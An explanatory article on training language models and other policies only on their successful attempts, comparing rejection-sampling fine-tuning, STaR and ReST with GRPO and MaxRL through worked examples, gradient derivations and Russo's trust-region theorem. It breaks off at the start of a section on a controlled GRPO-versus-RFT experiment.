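# Training only on successful outcomes in reinforcement learning: effects on learning speed, exploration and generalisation

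## What does it mean to train only on successful outcomes?

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by acting and receiving scores for the results, without being given the right action in advance. Most methods make actions that lead to good results more likely and actions that lead to bad results less likely. In success-only training, the system attempts a task many times, and a program or a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. The system then learns to imitate its successes and learns nothing from its failures. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, summarises the principle as "learn to act as you would have, given that you eventually succeed."

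### The vocabulary

A policy is the rule that picks actions. In a situation s, it assigns a probability π(a | s) to each possible action a, which modern systems compute with a neural network. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one). An attempt, also called an episode, trajectory or rollout, is one complete run at a task, for example from the question to the end of the answer. The reward is the number given to an attempt, here usually 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the verifier is whatever assigns it. A verifier for arithmetic may compare only the final numbers, without checking the working.

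A supervised update takes a situation and an action treated as correct, and changes the network's parameters to make that action more probable in that situation. The error is usually measured by the log loss, −log π(a | s), which is zero when the policy gives the action probability 1 and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Applying such updates to recorded behaviour is called behaviour cloning.

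A policy gradient method changes the parameters in the direction that raises the expected reward. The basic version, REINFORCE, calculates for each attempt the change that would make its actions more probable, and multiplies that change by the reward. With rewards of 0 and 1, the change for a failure is multiplied by zero, so plain REINFORCE ignores failures too. Subtracting a baseline from the reward makes failures count. The baseline is a reference reward, often an average, and the difference is called the advantage. A failure then has a negative advantage, so the update makes its actions less probable. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a policy gradient method for language models, compares answers to the same prompt by subtracting the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

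Entropy and pass@k help to show how training changes the variety of a policy's behaviour. Entropy, −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s), measures how spread out the policy's choices are, and it is zero when one choice has all the probability. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds, so pass@1 is the ordinary success rate. A policy that solves a problem one time in four has a pass@1 of 25 percent and a pass@8 of 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90 percent. Across a set of problems, training can raise average pass@1 but lower average pass@8 if the policy becomes more reliable on problems it could already solve but stops finding occasional solutions to the rest.

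### The loop

In its plainest form the procedure runs as follows.

1. Sample one or more attempts at each task from the current policy.
2. Have the verifier label every attempt.
3. Discard the failures.
4. Raise the log-probability of every action in every attempt that remains.
5. Stop, or go back to step 1 with the new policy.

Step 4 makes every part of a correct solution more probable, including any detours and any mistakes that later lines correct. The verifier evaluates only the whole attempt, so the loop has no information about which steps led to the correct result.

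With unlimited data and a network flexible enough to fit it, step 4 produces what Russo calls the success-conditioned policy, which is the old policy's action probabilities given that the attempt succeeded. Real training only approximates this policy.

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) ran the loop on GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters. One task was adding two whole numbers of up to five digits, with the carries written out. They found that the model eventually stops solving new problems under the plain loop, because a problem on which every attempt fails supplies no training signal. For each failed question, they therefore gave the model the correct answer as a hint, had it write working that led to that answer, and trained on the working with the hint removed from the prompt. The failed attempts themselves were still not used for training. GPT-J began with an accuracy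 below 1 percent on two-digit sums. After 16 rounds of the full method it reached 89.5 percent over all lengths, against 76.3 percent for a comparison model trained on 10,000 examples without any working. These figures include the effect of the hints, so they do not measure success-only training by itself.

### Eight answers to one sum

Suppose the prompt is 47 + 38 and the policy produces eight answers. Two give 85. One of these adds the columns and carries, and the other computes 50 + 38 and subtracts 3. Three forget the carry and give 75. The remaining three give 84, 95 and 715.

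The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. GRPO therefore gives each correct answer an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong answer one of −0.25/0.433 = −0.58.

| Final answer | Number of attempts | Reward | Weight of each in success-only training | Weight of each in GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 2 | 1 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 75 | 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |
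| 84, 95 or 715 | 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |

Success-only training updates the network using only the two correct answers, while GRPO uses all eight. Three of the eight contain the same mistake, a forgotten carry. GRPO lowers the probability of those three answers with a combined weight of 1.73, the same weight it uses to raise the probability of one correct answer. Success-only training has no term for them, so it doesn't penalise the mistake directly.

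The forgotten carry can still lose probability, because probabilities sum to one and whatever the two correct answers gain must come from other answers. A toy policy might hold one adjustable score for each complete answer, including its working, and turn the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total of the exponentiated scores. An update towards the two successes lowers the score of every other answer in proportion to its current probability. The common mistakes become less likely, but so does a third correct method that was not among the eight samples. Under GRPO the eight weights add to zero, so in this toy policy the scores of unsampled answers do not change. In a real network the answers share parameters, which makes the side effects harder to predict.

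If all eight answers are wrong, neither method learns from the sum, because success-only training has nothing to imitate and GRPO has no reward that differs from the mean. If all eight are right, GRPO's advantages are again all zero, while success-only training imitates all eight answers. *ReST-RL* (2025), which combines self-training with GRPO, removes prompts on which the standard deviation of the rewards falls below a threshold, because they would improve the policy very little.

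### Choices inside the recipe

The five steps leave some details unspecified, so two systems that follow them can still behave quite differently. Some of the disagreement between published results comes from these details.

Methods differ in how many rounds of sampling and training they use. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, used a single round. They first fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA models on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems with written solutions, and then sampled 100 new solutions per training question. They removed solutions with a wrong answer or a faulty calculation, kept one for each distinct list of equations, added these to the original data, and fine-tuned the pre-trained model again on the combined set. Accuracy rose from 35.9 to 41.7 percent for the 7-billion-parameter model and from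 43.0 to 49.1 percent for the 13-billion model, but barely changed for the 33-billion model, going from 54.6 to 54.5 percent. The 33-billion model averaged 88.7 correct solutions per question, but only 2.78 distinct ones, compared with 5.25 for the smallest model. Yuan and colleagues attribute its lack of improvement to this lack of variety, and acknowledge that other sampling settings might have produced more distinct solutions.

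When training runs for many rounds, the policy trained on the selected outcomes also generates the next batch of data, so this kind of narrowing can increase from round to round. It also matters which model each round starts from. Zelikman and colleagues restarted from the original pre-trained model each round to avoid overfitting, so each round influenced the next only through the examples it generated. Other versions continue training the latest network.

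Methods also differ in whether they train on old attempts. After one update, the policy differs from the one that produced the data, so further updates on the same batch use an older policy's attempts. Training on the current policy's attempts is called on-policy learning, and training on any others is called off-policy learning. Russo describes the off-policy version as a series of supervised steps towards a target set by the older policy, and notes that it is practical because producing and labelling attempts often takes far more resources than extra training on existing ones. *Simplifying Deep Reinforcement Learning via Self-Supervision* (Zha, Lai and colleagues, 2021) went further on small control tasks. Its learner stores its highest-scoring episodes in a buffer, whatever their age, and learns to imitate them, so it can keep training on an early episode until better ones replace it.

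That buffer also has no fixed line between success and failure. In one of the test tasks, a simulated taxi loses one point for each step and ten for each invalid pick-up or drop-off, and gains twenty for completing the trip. Early in training, the taxi wanders and makes many invalid moves even in the best stored episode, which stays in the buffer because the others are worse. The score needed to stay rises as the policy improves. A hard gate instead admits only correct answers and treats them all equally. Methods further along the same scale keep every attempt and weight it by how well it did, commonly by an exponential of its estimated value, with a setting that controls how steeply the weights rise. A poor attempt then has little influence, but the policy still learns to imitate it, whereas a negative advantage would make the policy less likely to repeat it.

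Training only on successes also requires a choice about how to weight different tasks. Suppose that, from eight attempts at each, an easy sum yields seven correct answers and a hard one yields one. Pooling the successes gives the easy sum seven of the eight training examples, whereas averaging within each sum first gives the two equal weight. This choice would not change the target for either sum if the policy had separate parameters for each. A neural network shares parameters across tasks, so the weighting determines which task prevails when their updates conflict. Published methods often set the weighting as a side effect of other design choices. Zelikman and colleagues generated one answer per question in each round, so each solved question entered the training set once. Yuan and colleagues removed duplicates, which reduces the advantage of easy questions but does not eliminate it.

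### One idea under many names

"Filtered behaviour cloning" is the most literal name for this method, which filters attempts by outcome and then trains the policy to imitate those that remain. Work on language models mostly uses other names.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) comes from Yuan and colleagues and originally meant one round of training a model on its own correct answers. The term has since also been used for training on another model's answers. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) describes RFT with a teacher model such as GPT-4 writing the answers and a filter removing the wrong ones. A student trained on that data imitates the teacher's successes, and its gains may come from the teacher's greater skill, so such results are weak evidence about a policy that learns from its own answers. Even in the work of Yuan and colleagues, the best score for the first 7-billion-parameter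 LLaMA model, 49.3 percent, came from merging correct solutions by several models.

STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) is the repeated loop of Zelikman and colleagues, with or without hints. ReST (Reinforced Self-Training) grew out of work on human preferences. It scores samples with a learned model of what people like, and it enlarges the dataset and improves the policy in separate stages, as the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) explains. The survey also describes a close relative, RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), which samples a batch, keeps the high-scoring part, fine-tunes on it and repeats. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) simplified ReST into ReST-EM, with a correct-or-incorrect reward for mathematics and code, and drew its theory from a 1997 paper by Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton. The distinctions later became less sharp, and *Towards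 System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) presents STaR, ReST-EM and RFT as a single approach.

Expert iteration is the older and broader idea, and Zelikman and colleagues credit it as an inspiration. In its original form, an apprentice plays against itself, a slower expert supplies better moves, the apprentice learns to imitate them, and the improved apprentice then takes the expert's place. For language models, the term now refers to repeated rounds of sampling, selecting and imitating. The "expert" is the policy combined with a filter, which works because sampling eight answers and keeping the correct ones produces better training data than sampling one.

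Return-conditioned policies, such as Decision Transformers and upside-down reinforcement learning, belong to the family of success-only methods even though they normally train on all attempts, including failures. During training, the network receives each attempt's eventual score as an extra input. When using the trained network, the operator asks for a high score. Failures therefore change the parameters, but only as examples of how to get a low score. Russo groups these methods with filtered imitation because both are designed to learn the action probabilities associated with success.

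### Where the idea came from and where it is in use

In 1948, Alan Turing described a method close to training only on successes. In his design for a "pleasure-pain system", the machine fills gaps in its behaviour with random tentative entries, which pain cancels and pleasure makes permanent. Mathematical research on learning automata, simple devices that adjust the probabilities of a few actions, later produced an exact equivalent called linear reward-inaction, which changes nothing after a failure.

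Bernard Widrow's work at Stanford is a more surprising ancestor. *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks* (Widrow and Lehr, 1990) dates his "punish/reward" or "bootstrapping" algorithm to the mid-1960s. Stanford University's *Publications of Bernard Widrow* includes a 1966 conference paper on bootstrap learning and a fuller account from 1973, written with Narendra Gupta and Sidhartha Maitra. The learner was an Adaline, a unit that outputs +1 or −1 depending on a weighted sum of its inputs. Ordinary training needs a teacher who knows the right output for each input. Widrow, Gupta and Maitra instead used a critic, who only says at the end whether things went well, and applied the method to blackjack. Their "selective bootstrap" rule trained the unit towards the outputs it had just produced if it won, exactly as in step 4 above, and towards the opposite outputs if it lost.

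So the 1973 rule did learn from failure, which was easy because each decision had only two options, and if one looked bad, the obvious choice was to try the other. A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens, so a wrong answer doesn't show it which answer is right. It is easier to learn from a correct answer, which is already a complete example to copy.

Meta used rejection sampling to fit the answers of Llama 2, a widely used chat model released in 2023, to human preferences. In 2026, Russo called rejection sampling followed by fine-tuning a core component of post-training. His other examples include DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose training used the strategy to stabilise reinforcement learning, and robots that train on their own attempts after an automatic success detector has filtered them.

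Some researchers have recently changed the selection step because they distrust it. *Don't lie to your friends* (2025) applies ReST to groups of language models that answer questions together and must choose between actions such as answering and searching. Keeping every high-reward attempt would include lucky guesses in the fine-tuning data, so the method first looks for sequences of actions that reliably earn good rewards, then picks the best attempt that follows such a sequence.

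## What does success-only training optimise?

A single small update on fresh successes points in the same direction as a REINFORCE update, so on average it raises the success rate. Training to completion on one fixed batch instead produces the success-conditioned policy. Both use the same update rule and differ only in how much training happens between batches of attempts. With several tasks, the choice between dividing the update by the number of attempts and dividing it by the number of successes changes how much the hard tasks count.

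### One update on fresh attempts

Take a single task. Let π(y) be the probability that the policy produces the complete attempt y, let R(y) be the attempt's reward of 0 or 1, and let p be the success rate, which is the sum of π(y) over all successful attempts. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the list of slopes of a quantity with respect to each of the policy's parameters. REINFORCE relies on a fact from calculus, ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y). Summing it over the successful attempts gives

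∇p = E[R(y) ∇log π(y)],

where E is the average over attempts by the current policy.

Success-only training averages ∇log π(y) over the successes alone. Since a fraction p of all attempts succeed, this average equals the one above divided by p:

E[∇log π(y) | success] = ∇p / p = ∇log p.

Russo proves the same identity for tasks with many steps, where the log-probabilities of the actions add up. Dividing the gradient by the success rate, which is positive, doesn't change its direction. A learner that takes one imitation step and then makes new attempts is therefore running REINFORCE with a step size that grows as the success rate falls.

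For example, a policy with two possible answers and one adjustable score might give the right answer with probability p = 0.25. As the score rises, p increases with slope p(1 − p) = 0.1875, which is the REINFORCE gradient. The log-probability of the right answer increases with slope 1 − p = 0.75, which is the imitation gradient. The imitation gradient is therefore larger by a factor of 1/p = 4.

Subtracting a baseline from the rewards lets failures contribute to the update without changing its expected value. A constant baseline b changes the expected gradient by −b·E[∇log π(y)], which is zero because the probabilities of all attempts sum to one. If b equals the success rate p, each success has weight 1 − p and each failure has weight −p, as in the derivation in *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026). In the two-answer policy, successes then supply three-quarters of the expected gradient and failures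 one quarter, and the total is still 0.1875.

The baseline reduces the variance of the estimate from 0.105 to 0.047. Without it, the estimate from one attempt is 0.75 a quarter of the time and zero otherwise. With it, the estimate is 0.5625 after a success and 0.0625 after a failure. So on fresh attempts, discarding the failures makes the update noisier but doesn't change its expected value.

### Dividing by attempts or by successes

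The factor 1/p matters when there are several tasks, because p differs from task to task. Suppose the policy attempts each task N times and succeeds K times. The learner sums the gradients of the K successes and can then divide by N or by K.

Dividing by N gives an estimate of ∇p, so the objective is the success rate averaged over tasks. Dividing by K takes a few more steps to work out. Whenever there is at least one success, the average gradient of the successes has expectation ∇p/p, whatever the value of K. The chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N, and a task without any contributes nothing. The expected update is therefore

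((1 − (1 − p)^N) / p) ∇p = [1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … + (1 − p)^(N−1)] ∇p.

Pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, and its gradient is k(1 − p)^(k−1) ∇p. Each term in the square brackets, multiplied by ∇p, is thus the gradient of one pass@k divided by k. Dividing by the successes raises

pass@1 + pass@2/2 + pass@3/3 + … + pass@N/N.

As N grows, the gradient of this sum approaches ∇log p. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derived the logarithm, and *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) added the series in pass@k and used it to build a method called MaxRL. With one attempt per task, only the pass@1 term remains, and the two ways of dividing are equivalent. More attempts per task reduce the noise under either rule, but under division by K they also move the objective closer to log p.

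Davis and Recht suggest sampling answers to each task until a fixed number are correct, so that training optimises log p exactly. This takes an average of 1/p attempts per correct answer, or 20 attempts when the success rate is 5 percent, and it never finishes on a task the policy cannot solve.

For a large group, the standard deviation in GRPO's advantage is close to √(p(1 − p)), so the expected update is ∇p divided by that quantity. This is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p, and Davis and Recht identify arcsin √p as GRPO's approximate objective. All three objectives rise with p, but they differ in the weight on ∇p, which determines how strongly each task affects the shared parameters.

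| Rule | Objective for each task | Weight on ∇p | Weight at p = 0.5 | Weight at p = 0.05 | Weight at p = 0.05 with eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by all attempts | p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Divide by the task's successes | log p | 1/p | 2 | 20 | 6.7 |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin √p | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 2 | 4.6 | 2.5 |

The last column applies the formulas for finite groups to N = 8. A group that small often contains no success on a task that the policy solves 5 percent of the time, so the extra emphasis on hard tasks is much weaker than under the limiting formulas. GRPO's weight is symmetric around a success rate of one half, so a task that the policy solves 95 percent of the time gets the same weight, 4.6, as one it solves 5 percent of the time. Under log p, the easier task's weight is 1.05.

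These weights multiply ∇p, which is often small on a hard task. In the two-answer policy, the slope of p is 0.25 for a medium task with a success rate of 50 percent and 0.0475 for a hard task with a success rate of 5 percent. Under the plain success rate, the gradient on the hard task's score is therefore about a fifth as large as the medium task's. Under log p, the hard task has the larger gradient, at 0.95 compared with 0.5 for the medium one. Under GRPO, the hard task's gradient is again smaller, at 0.22 compared with 0.5.

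In practice, MaxRL also subtracts the mean reward, then divides by the mean, whereas GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If two of eight answers to 47 + 38 are correct, MaxRL gives each success +3 and each failure −1, while GRPO gives +1.73 and −0.58. On any one prompt, the two methods' values are in the same proportion, so the methods differ only in how much weight they give each prompt relative to the others. The practical version of MaxRL skips prompts without a success, which removes the last term of the series, so with N attempts it targets the sum up to pass@(N − 1).

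The extra weight on hard tasks disappears if the learner pools the successes from all tasks and divides by their total number. A hard task has a larger gradient per success but proportionally fewer successes, so the two effects cancel. In the earlier example, the easy sum had seven correct answers out of eight and the hard sum had one. Averaging within each sum first gives weights on ∇p of 8/7 (about 1.14) for the easy sum and 8 for the hard one. Pooling gives both a weight of 2, the inverse of the overall success rate. Pooled rejection-sampling fine-tuning therefore starts by raising the ordinary success rate, and only averaging task by task gives the logarithmic objective.

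### Is any of these objectives the right one?

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* argues for maximising log p, the logarithm of the success rate p. Supervised learning maximises the log-probability of the correct label, and on this view reinforcement learning on p is a first-order approximation to that objective, used because nobody can differentiate through the sampling step. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer log p, or any other rescaling, to p itself. They point out that log p is a maximum-likelihood objective in the ordinary sense only if a question has a single correct answer.

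They start with a single question, where every increasing function of p reaches its maximum at the same p. With many questions, a sufficiently flexible policy can answer all of them correctly, so the best solution is still the same under every rescaling. They compare the dispute to the choice between log loss and hinge loss in classification, where the better loss depends on the task.

The objectives can rank policies differently when doing better on one task means doing worse on another. Suppose one set of parameters solves each of two tasks half the time, and another solves the first task always and the second 10 percent of the time. The average success rate is higher for the second set, 0.55 against 0.5, and so is the arcsine objective. The logarithmic objective is higher for the first set, because it depends on ratios, and a fall from 50 to 10 percent is a fivefold loss while a rise from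 50 to 100 percent is only a doubling. Which set is better depends on whether the user wants many correct answers or some chance on every task.

Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, makes the choice adjustable by using the weight p^(−γ). Setting γ to 0 gives the plain success rate, 1 gives its logarithm, and larger values favour hard tasks even more. A larger weight also produces a larger step, so Zheng compares the settings at equal step length. The best γ depends on the measure the user cares about, how easily training moves each task's success rate, and how noisy the estimate is. High values add noise because they put the largest multipliers on groups with one or two successes. In this analysis, γ = 1 is a useful reference point but not necessarily the best everywhere.

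Experiments so far fit the view that the best rescaling varies. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that giving some prompts more weight based on their success rate can help, particularly when training starts from scratch. MaxRL's objective also outperforms GRPO's in MaxRL's own tests. Neither finding identifies a rescaling that is best in general, and Davis and Recht's doubt seems right as a default.

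*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) extends the logarithmic objective to graded rewards by applying every pass mark between 0 and 1. An attempt that scores 0.7 succeeds at every mark below 0.7, and the objective is the log-probability of success averaged over all marks. At each mark, the attempts that pass share one unit of credit equally. If three attempts score 0.2, 0.5 and 1, the best one shares the credit at marks up to 0.5 and gets all the credit above 0.5, so its total weight is 0.72. Under the ordinary average reward, its weight would be 0.33. When rewards are only 0 or 1, the same attempts succeed at every mark, and the method reduces to MaxRL.

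### Several updates on old attempts

The gradient results above assume that the current policy π generated the attempts. In off-policy learning, an older policy μ generated them, so the average of ∇log π(y) over the attempts is no longer zero. Following this average trains π to imitate everything μ did, including its failures. Subtracting a positive baseline therefore pushes π away from μ's behaviour.

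The baseline affects only noise when training on fresh attempts, but it becomes part of the objective when training on attempts from an older policy. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) shows this using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The baseline acts as a KL term that pushes the policy away from μ when the baseline is positive and pulls it towards μ when the baseline is negative. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) also finds that lowering the baseline adds some imitation of the older policy.

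Learning from failures can then make training unstable. With a positive baseline b, each failed attempt adds −b log π(y) to the quantity that training maximises, and this term grows without limit as π(y) approaches zero. Training can therefore keep raising the objective by making one old failure less and less probable, regardless of the effect on the rest of the network. Fresh sampling prevents this, because attempts that the policy rarely makes seldom appear in new data. Le Roux and colleagues saw the problem when they trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on GSM8K with rewards of +1 and −1 and no correction for the age of the data. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of the model's solutions contained no recognisable final answer.

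The textbook correction makes the gradient estimate unbiased by multiplying each old attempt's update by π(y)/μ(y), the ratio of its current probability to its original one. This ratio is a product over all tokens, so small changes compound in long answers. If each of 500 tokens has become 1 percent more probable, the answer's weight is 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) explains that modern variants therefore clip or normalise the ratios, and that this adds some bias but makes training more stable.

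Success-only training needs no such correction to stay stable. Its objective has an upper bound because log-probabilities cannot exceed zero. Old successes also remain usable because they define a fixed target. However, the learner is no longer guaranteed to follow the current policy's gradient at each step. It also stays close to the older policy's behaviour, which, as Le Roux and colleagues note, limits how far it can progress before it needs new attempts.

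### Why a large step can still be safe

A gradient only describes small changes, so it cannot explain why training to completion on a fixed batch should help. Dayan and Hinton (1997) gave the first good explanation in *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*. They studied an earlier procedure of Hinton's that didn't follow a gradient, and proved that under certain conditions it always increases the average reward, even when it makes large changes to the parameters. They did this by mapping the procedure onto a form of expectation-maximisation, a statistical method for fitting a model when part of the data is hidden.

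In success-only training, the observed fact is that the attempt succeeded, and the hidden part is which attempt it was. The expectation step calculates how likely each attempt is, given success. Sampling attempts and keeping the successful ones approximates this step. The maximisation step then fits the policy to those attempts by imitation. Each round can only raise p, the probability of success.

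The guarantee covers incomplete training too. Averaged over the old policy's successes, the ratio of an attempt's new probability to its old one cannot exceed p_new/p_old, because the successes that the old policy could make are at most all the successes there are. The average of a ratio is never smaller than the exponential of its average logarithm, so

p_new ≥ p_old × e^d,

where d is the fall in log loss per successful attempt. A fall of 0.1 guarantees that the success rate rises by at least 10.5 percent of its old value. Le Roux and colleagues use a slightly looser bound, with 1 + d in place of e^d. In both, the loss has to fall on average over all the successes that the old policy might have produced. Lower loss on the particular successes in the training batch guarantees nothing.

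### Russo's trust-region theorem

Russo describes the end point of complete training more precisely. Call the old policy π₀. Let Q(s, a) be the probability of eventual success if the learner takes action a in situation s and then continues with π₀, and let V(s) be the average of Q over the actions that π₀ would take. By Bayes' rule, the success-conditioned policy is

π₊(a | s) = π₀(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s).

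An action becomes more probable if it leads to success more often than average in that situation, and less probable if it leads to success less often. Since Q cannot exceed 1, no action's probability can grow by more than a factor of 1/V(s). For example, if the old policy π₀ succeeds half the time from a given state, no action's probability there can more than double. An action that π₀ never takes still has zero probability after training.

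Russo's result is that π₊ exactly solves a trust-region problem. Methods of this kind look for the largest improvement available within a limited distance of the old policy. They need the limit because they estimate the improvement as though the new policy would visit the same situations as the old one, and the estimate gets worse as the policies diverge. Success conditioning maximises this estimated improvement subject to a limit on the chi-squared divergence,

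χ²(π, π₀) = Σ π₀(a | s) × (π(a | s)/π₀(a | s) − 1)²,

averaged over the situations that occur in successful attempts.

The size of the limit comes from a quantity that Russo calls action-influence. It is the variance of Q over the old policy's actions, divided by the square of their mean. Action-influence is zero if every action in a situation is equally likely to lead to success, and also if the policy always picks the same action. The theorem says that three quantities are equal in every situation:

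- the relative improvement from choosing one action by π₊ and then continuing with π₀;
- the chi-squared divergence between π₊ and π₀;
- the action-influence.

The proof uses the formula for π₊, by which an action's new probability divided by its old one, minus 1, equals its relative advantage, (Q − V)/V. The average of the squared relative advantage under the old policy is the chi-squared divergence, and it is also the action-influence by definition. The relative improvement is the average relative advantage under the new policy, which equals the same number. The update is optimal because, for a given chi-squared divergence, the estimated improvement is greatest when the changes in probability are proportional to the advantages, as they are here.

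Russo then shows that when the new policy also makes every later decision, the true improvement is at least as large as the action-influence. Exact success conditioning therefore never lowers the success rate in any situation, and it can fail only by barely changing the policy.

The chi-squared limit is conservative, at least about moving probability to rare actions. In Russo's example, a policy has action probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Moving all the probability to one of the common actions gives a chi-squared divergence of about 1.04, whereas moving it all to the rare action gives 49. The KL divergences of the new policy from the old one are 0.71 and 3.9 for the same moves. TRPO, a well-known trust-region method, measures KL in the opposite direction, so the new policy cannot drop any action altogether, whereas success conditioning readily drops actions.

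The update is optimal only for a limit set by the data, which nobody chose as the best trade-off between risk and improvement. As long as no probability became negative, a step twice as long in the same direction would solve the same problem with a limit four times as large. The theorem explains the direction of the update and why the update is safe, but it gives no reason to think the step length is right. In some problems, the length is very poor.

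### Two cases over repeated rounds

Russo's example of a poor step is a choice between two slot-machine arms that succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. The old policy picks each arm half the time. The better arm accounts for 50.5 percent of the successes, so π₊ picks it with probability 0.505. The success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.50005, which closes 1 percent of the gap to always choosing the better arm. Action-influence is 0.0001, exactly equal to the relative improvement in the success rate.

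Each further round multiplies the odds in favour of the better arm by the same factor, 0.505/0.495, or about 1.02. Raising the odds from 1 to 9, a probability of 90 percent, takes about 110 exact rounds. The success rate by then is 0.504. In this example, slow learning wastes many rounds but loses little reward, because the arms' success rates hardly differ.

Suppose one action always succeeds and every other action succeeds 10 percent of the time, but the old policy takes the first action only 1 percent of the time. Each round multiplies the odds of taking the first action by 1/0.1 = 10.

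| Exact rounds completed | Probability of the good action | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10.9% |
| 1 | 9% | 18.3% |
| 2 | 50% | 55.2% |
| 3 | 91% | 91.9% |

This action did not stay rare for long, even though the chi-squared divergence heavily penalises raising the probability of rare actions. Action-influence in the first round is 0.67, so the limit on that divergence is wide. For a single decision, the speed of learning depends on the ratio of the actions' success rates, and the starting probability only determines how far the good action's probability has to rise. The absolute difference in success rates matters less. Arms that succeed 1 percent and 2 percent of the time differ by one percentage point, like the pair above, but the odds of choosing the better arm double every round.

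In both cases the outcome is still uncertain after the learner has chosen its action. When a fixed verifier grades a language model, however, the complete text determines whether the answer counts as correct. The exact success-conditioned policy π₊ then reproduces the distribution of the old policy's successful answers, so after one round it would solve, on every attempt, every training problem that the old policy had any chance of solving. No real model does this, for reasons the theorem does not cover.

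### Finite data and imperfect fitting

Russo acknowledges that his results do not address finite data, the limits of the network or large-scale optimisation, except for one bound on the effect of imperfect fitting. If the trained policy's log loss on successful attempts exceeds that of π₊ by Δ, and the text alone determines what happens next, the two policies' success rates differ by at most √(Δ/2).

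This bound guarantees little unless the fit is very good. Δ is summed over the whole attempt, so an excess of 0.001 per token adds up to 0.5 over a 500-token answer, which allows a difference of 50 percentage points. An excess of 0.02 for the entire answer would keep the difference within 10 points. In environments with random events, the bound also includes a factor for the mismatch between the situations in the successful attempts and those that arise under the new policy.

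The three-way equality suggests a way to check training without sampling or labelling anything new. An engineer can compute the chi-squared distance between the new model and the old one on successful attempts held out from training. For the exact π₊, this distance equals the first-order relative improvement. But a trained network can also differ from the old model because it has memorised quirks of its examples, and then the distance would overstate the gain. Russo leaves open how well the measure works in realistic training.

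Finite samples are a particular problem when actions have little influence on success. With the two nearly equal arms, a round with no sampling error shifts the better arm's share from 50 to 50.5 percent. With 1,000 successes, chance typically moves the observed share by about 1.6 percentage points. The first round therefore has about a 38 percent chance of moving the policy towards the worse arm, and the next round starts from the resulting policy.

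## Does it learn faster or slower than using the full reward?

### Waiting for the first success

Success-only training cannot start until the policy succeeds at least once. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.001, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is 1 − 0.999⁶⁴, or about 6 percent. Without a success, there is nothing to imitate and the policy doesn't change. It takes about 693 attempts to have an even chance of a success, and about 3,000 to have a 95 percent chance.

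With rewards of 0 and 1, GRPO also learns nothing when all 64 answers fail. A policy gradient method with a fixed positive baseline does change the policy, but only by making those 64 answers less likely. This helps little when almost every possible answer is wrong.

*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) reports what was probably a cold start of this kind on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored zero before training and still scored zero after GRPO, after success-only training, and after a version that used both successes and failures. The 3-billion-parameter model in the same family went from almost zero to about 55 percent with each of the three methods.

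The usual remedy is to start with a policy that already succeeds sometimes. In *HexIt*, Narayanan and Persson (2026) trained a policy to divide solid shapes into well-shaped six-sided blocks, one small edit at a time. A typical solution takes about 150 decisions, and random play produced none in 18,000 episodes. So they first trained the policy to imitate solutions they could construct by rule for certain families of solids, then let it learn from its own successes. The hints used by Zelikman and colleagues served the same purpose.

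Having many tasks also helps. With 1,000 tasks, a success rate of 0.001 and 64 attempts at each task, about 62 tasks should yield at least one success, and what the policy learns from those may raise its chances on the rest. Partial credit can help too, because it ranks some failures above others. Training only on complete successes discards that ranking, so the full reward has a clear advantage when partial credit is available.

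Once successes begin to appear, failures at first contribute little to learning. With a baseline equal to the success rate p, failures supply a fraction p of the expected gradient, or a thousandth of it at p = 0.001. Including them also does little to reduce noise. In the two-answer policy used earlier, subtracting the baseline cuts the variance of the gradient estimate by more than half at p = 0.25, but by only 0.2 percent at p = 0.001. On this reasoning, success-only training should learn about as fast as training on the full reward early on, and any disadvantage from ignoring failures should appear later.

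### A controlled test on a counting task

*Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared GRPO and RFT using the same prompts and verifier, and GRPO did clearly better. Both methods trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter language model, on a synthetic counting task. One of the hard problems is to take the integers from 3 to 51, keep those that are even and divisible by 8, square them, reverse the digits of each square and find the median. Every answer is a single integer, so the verifier can check it exactly.

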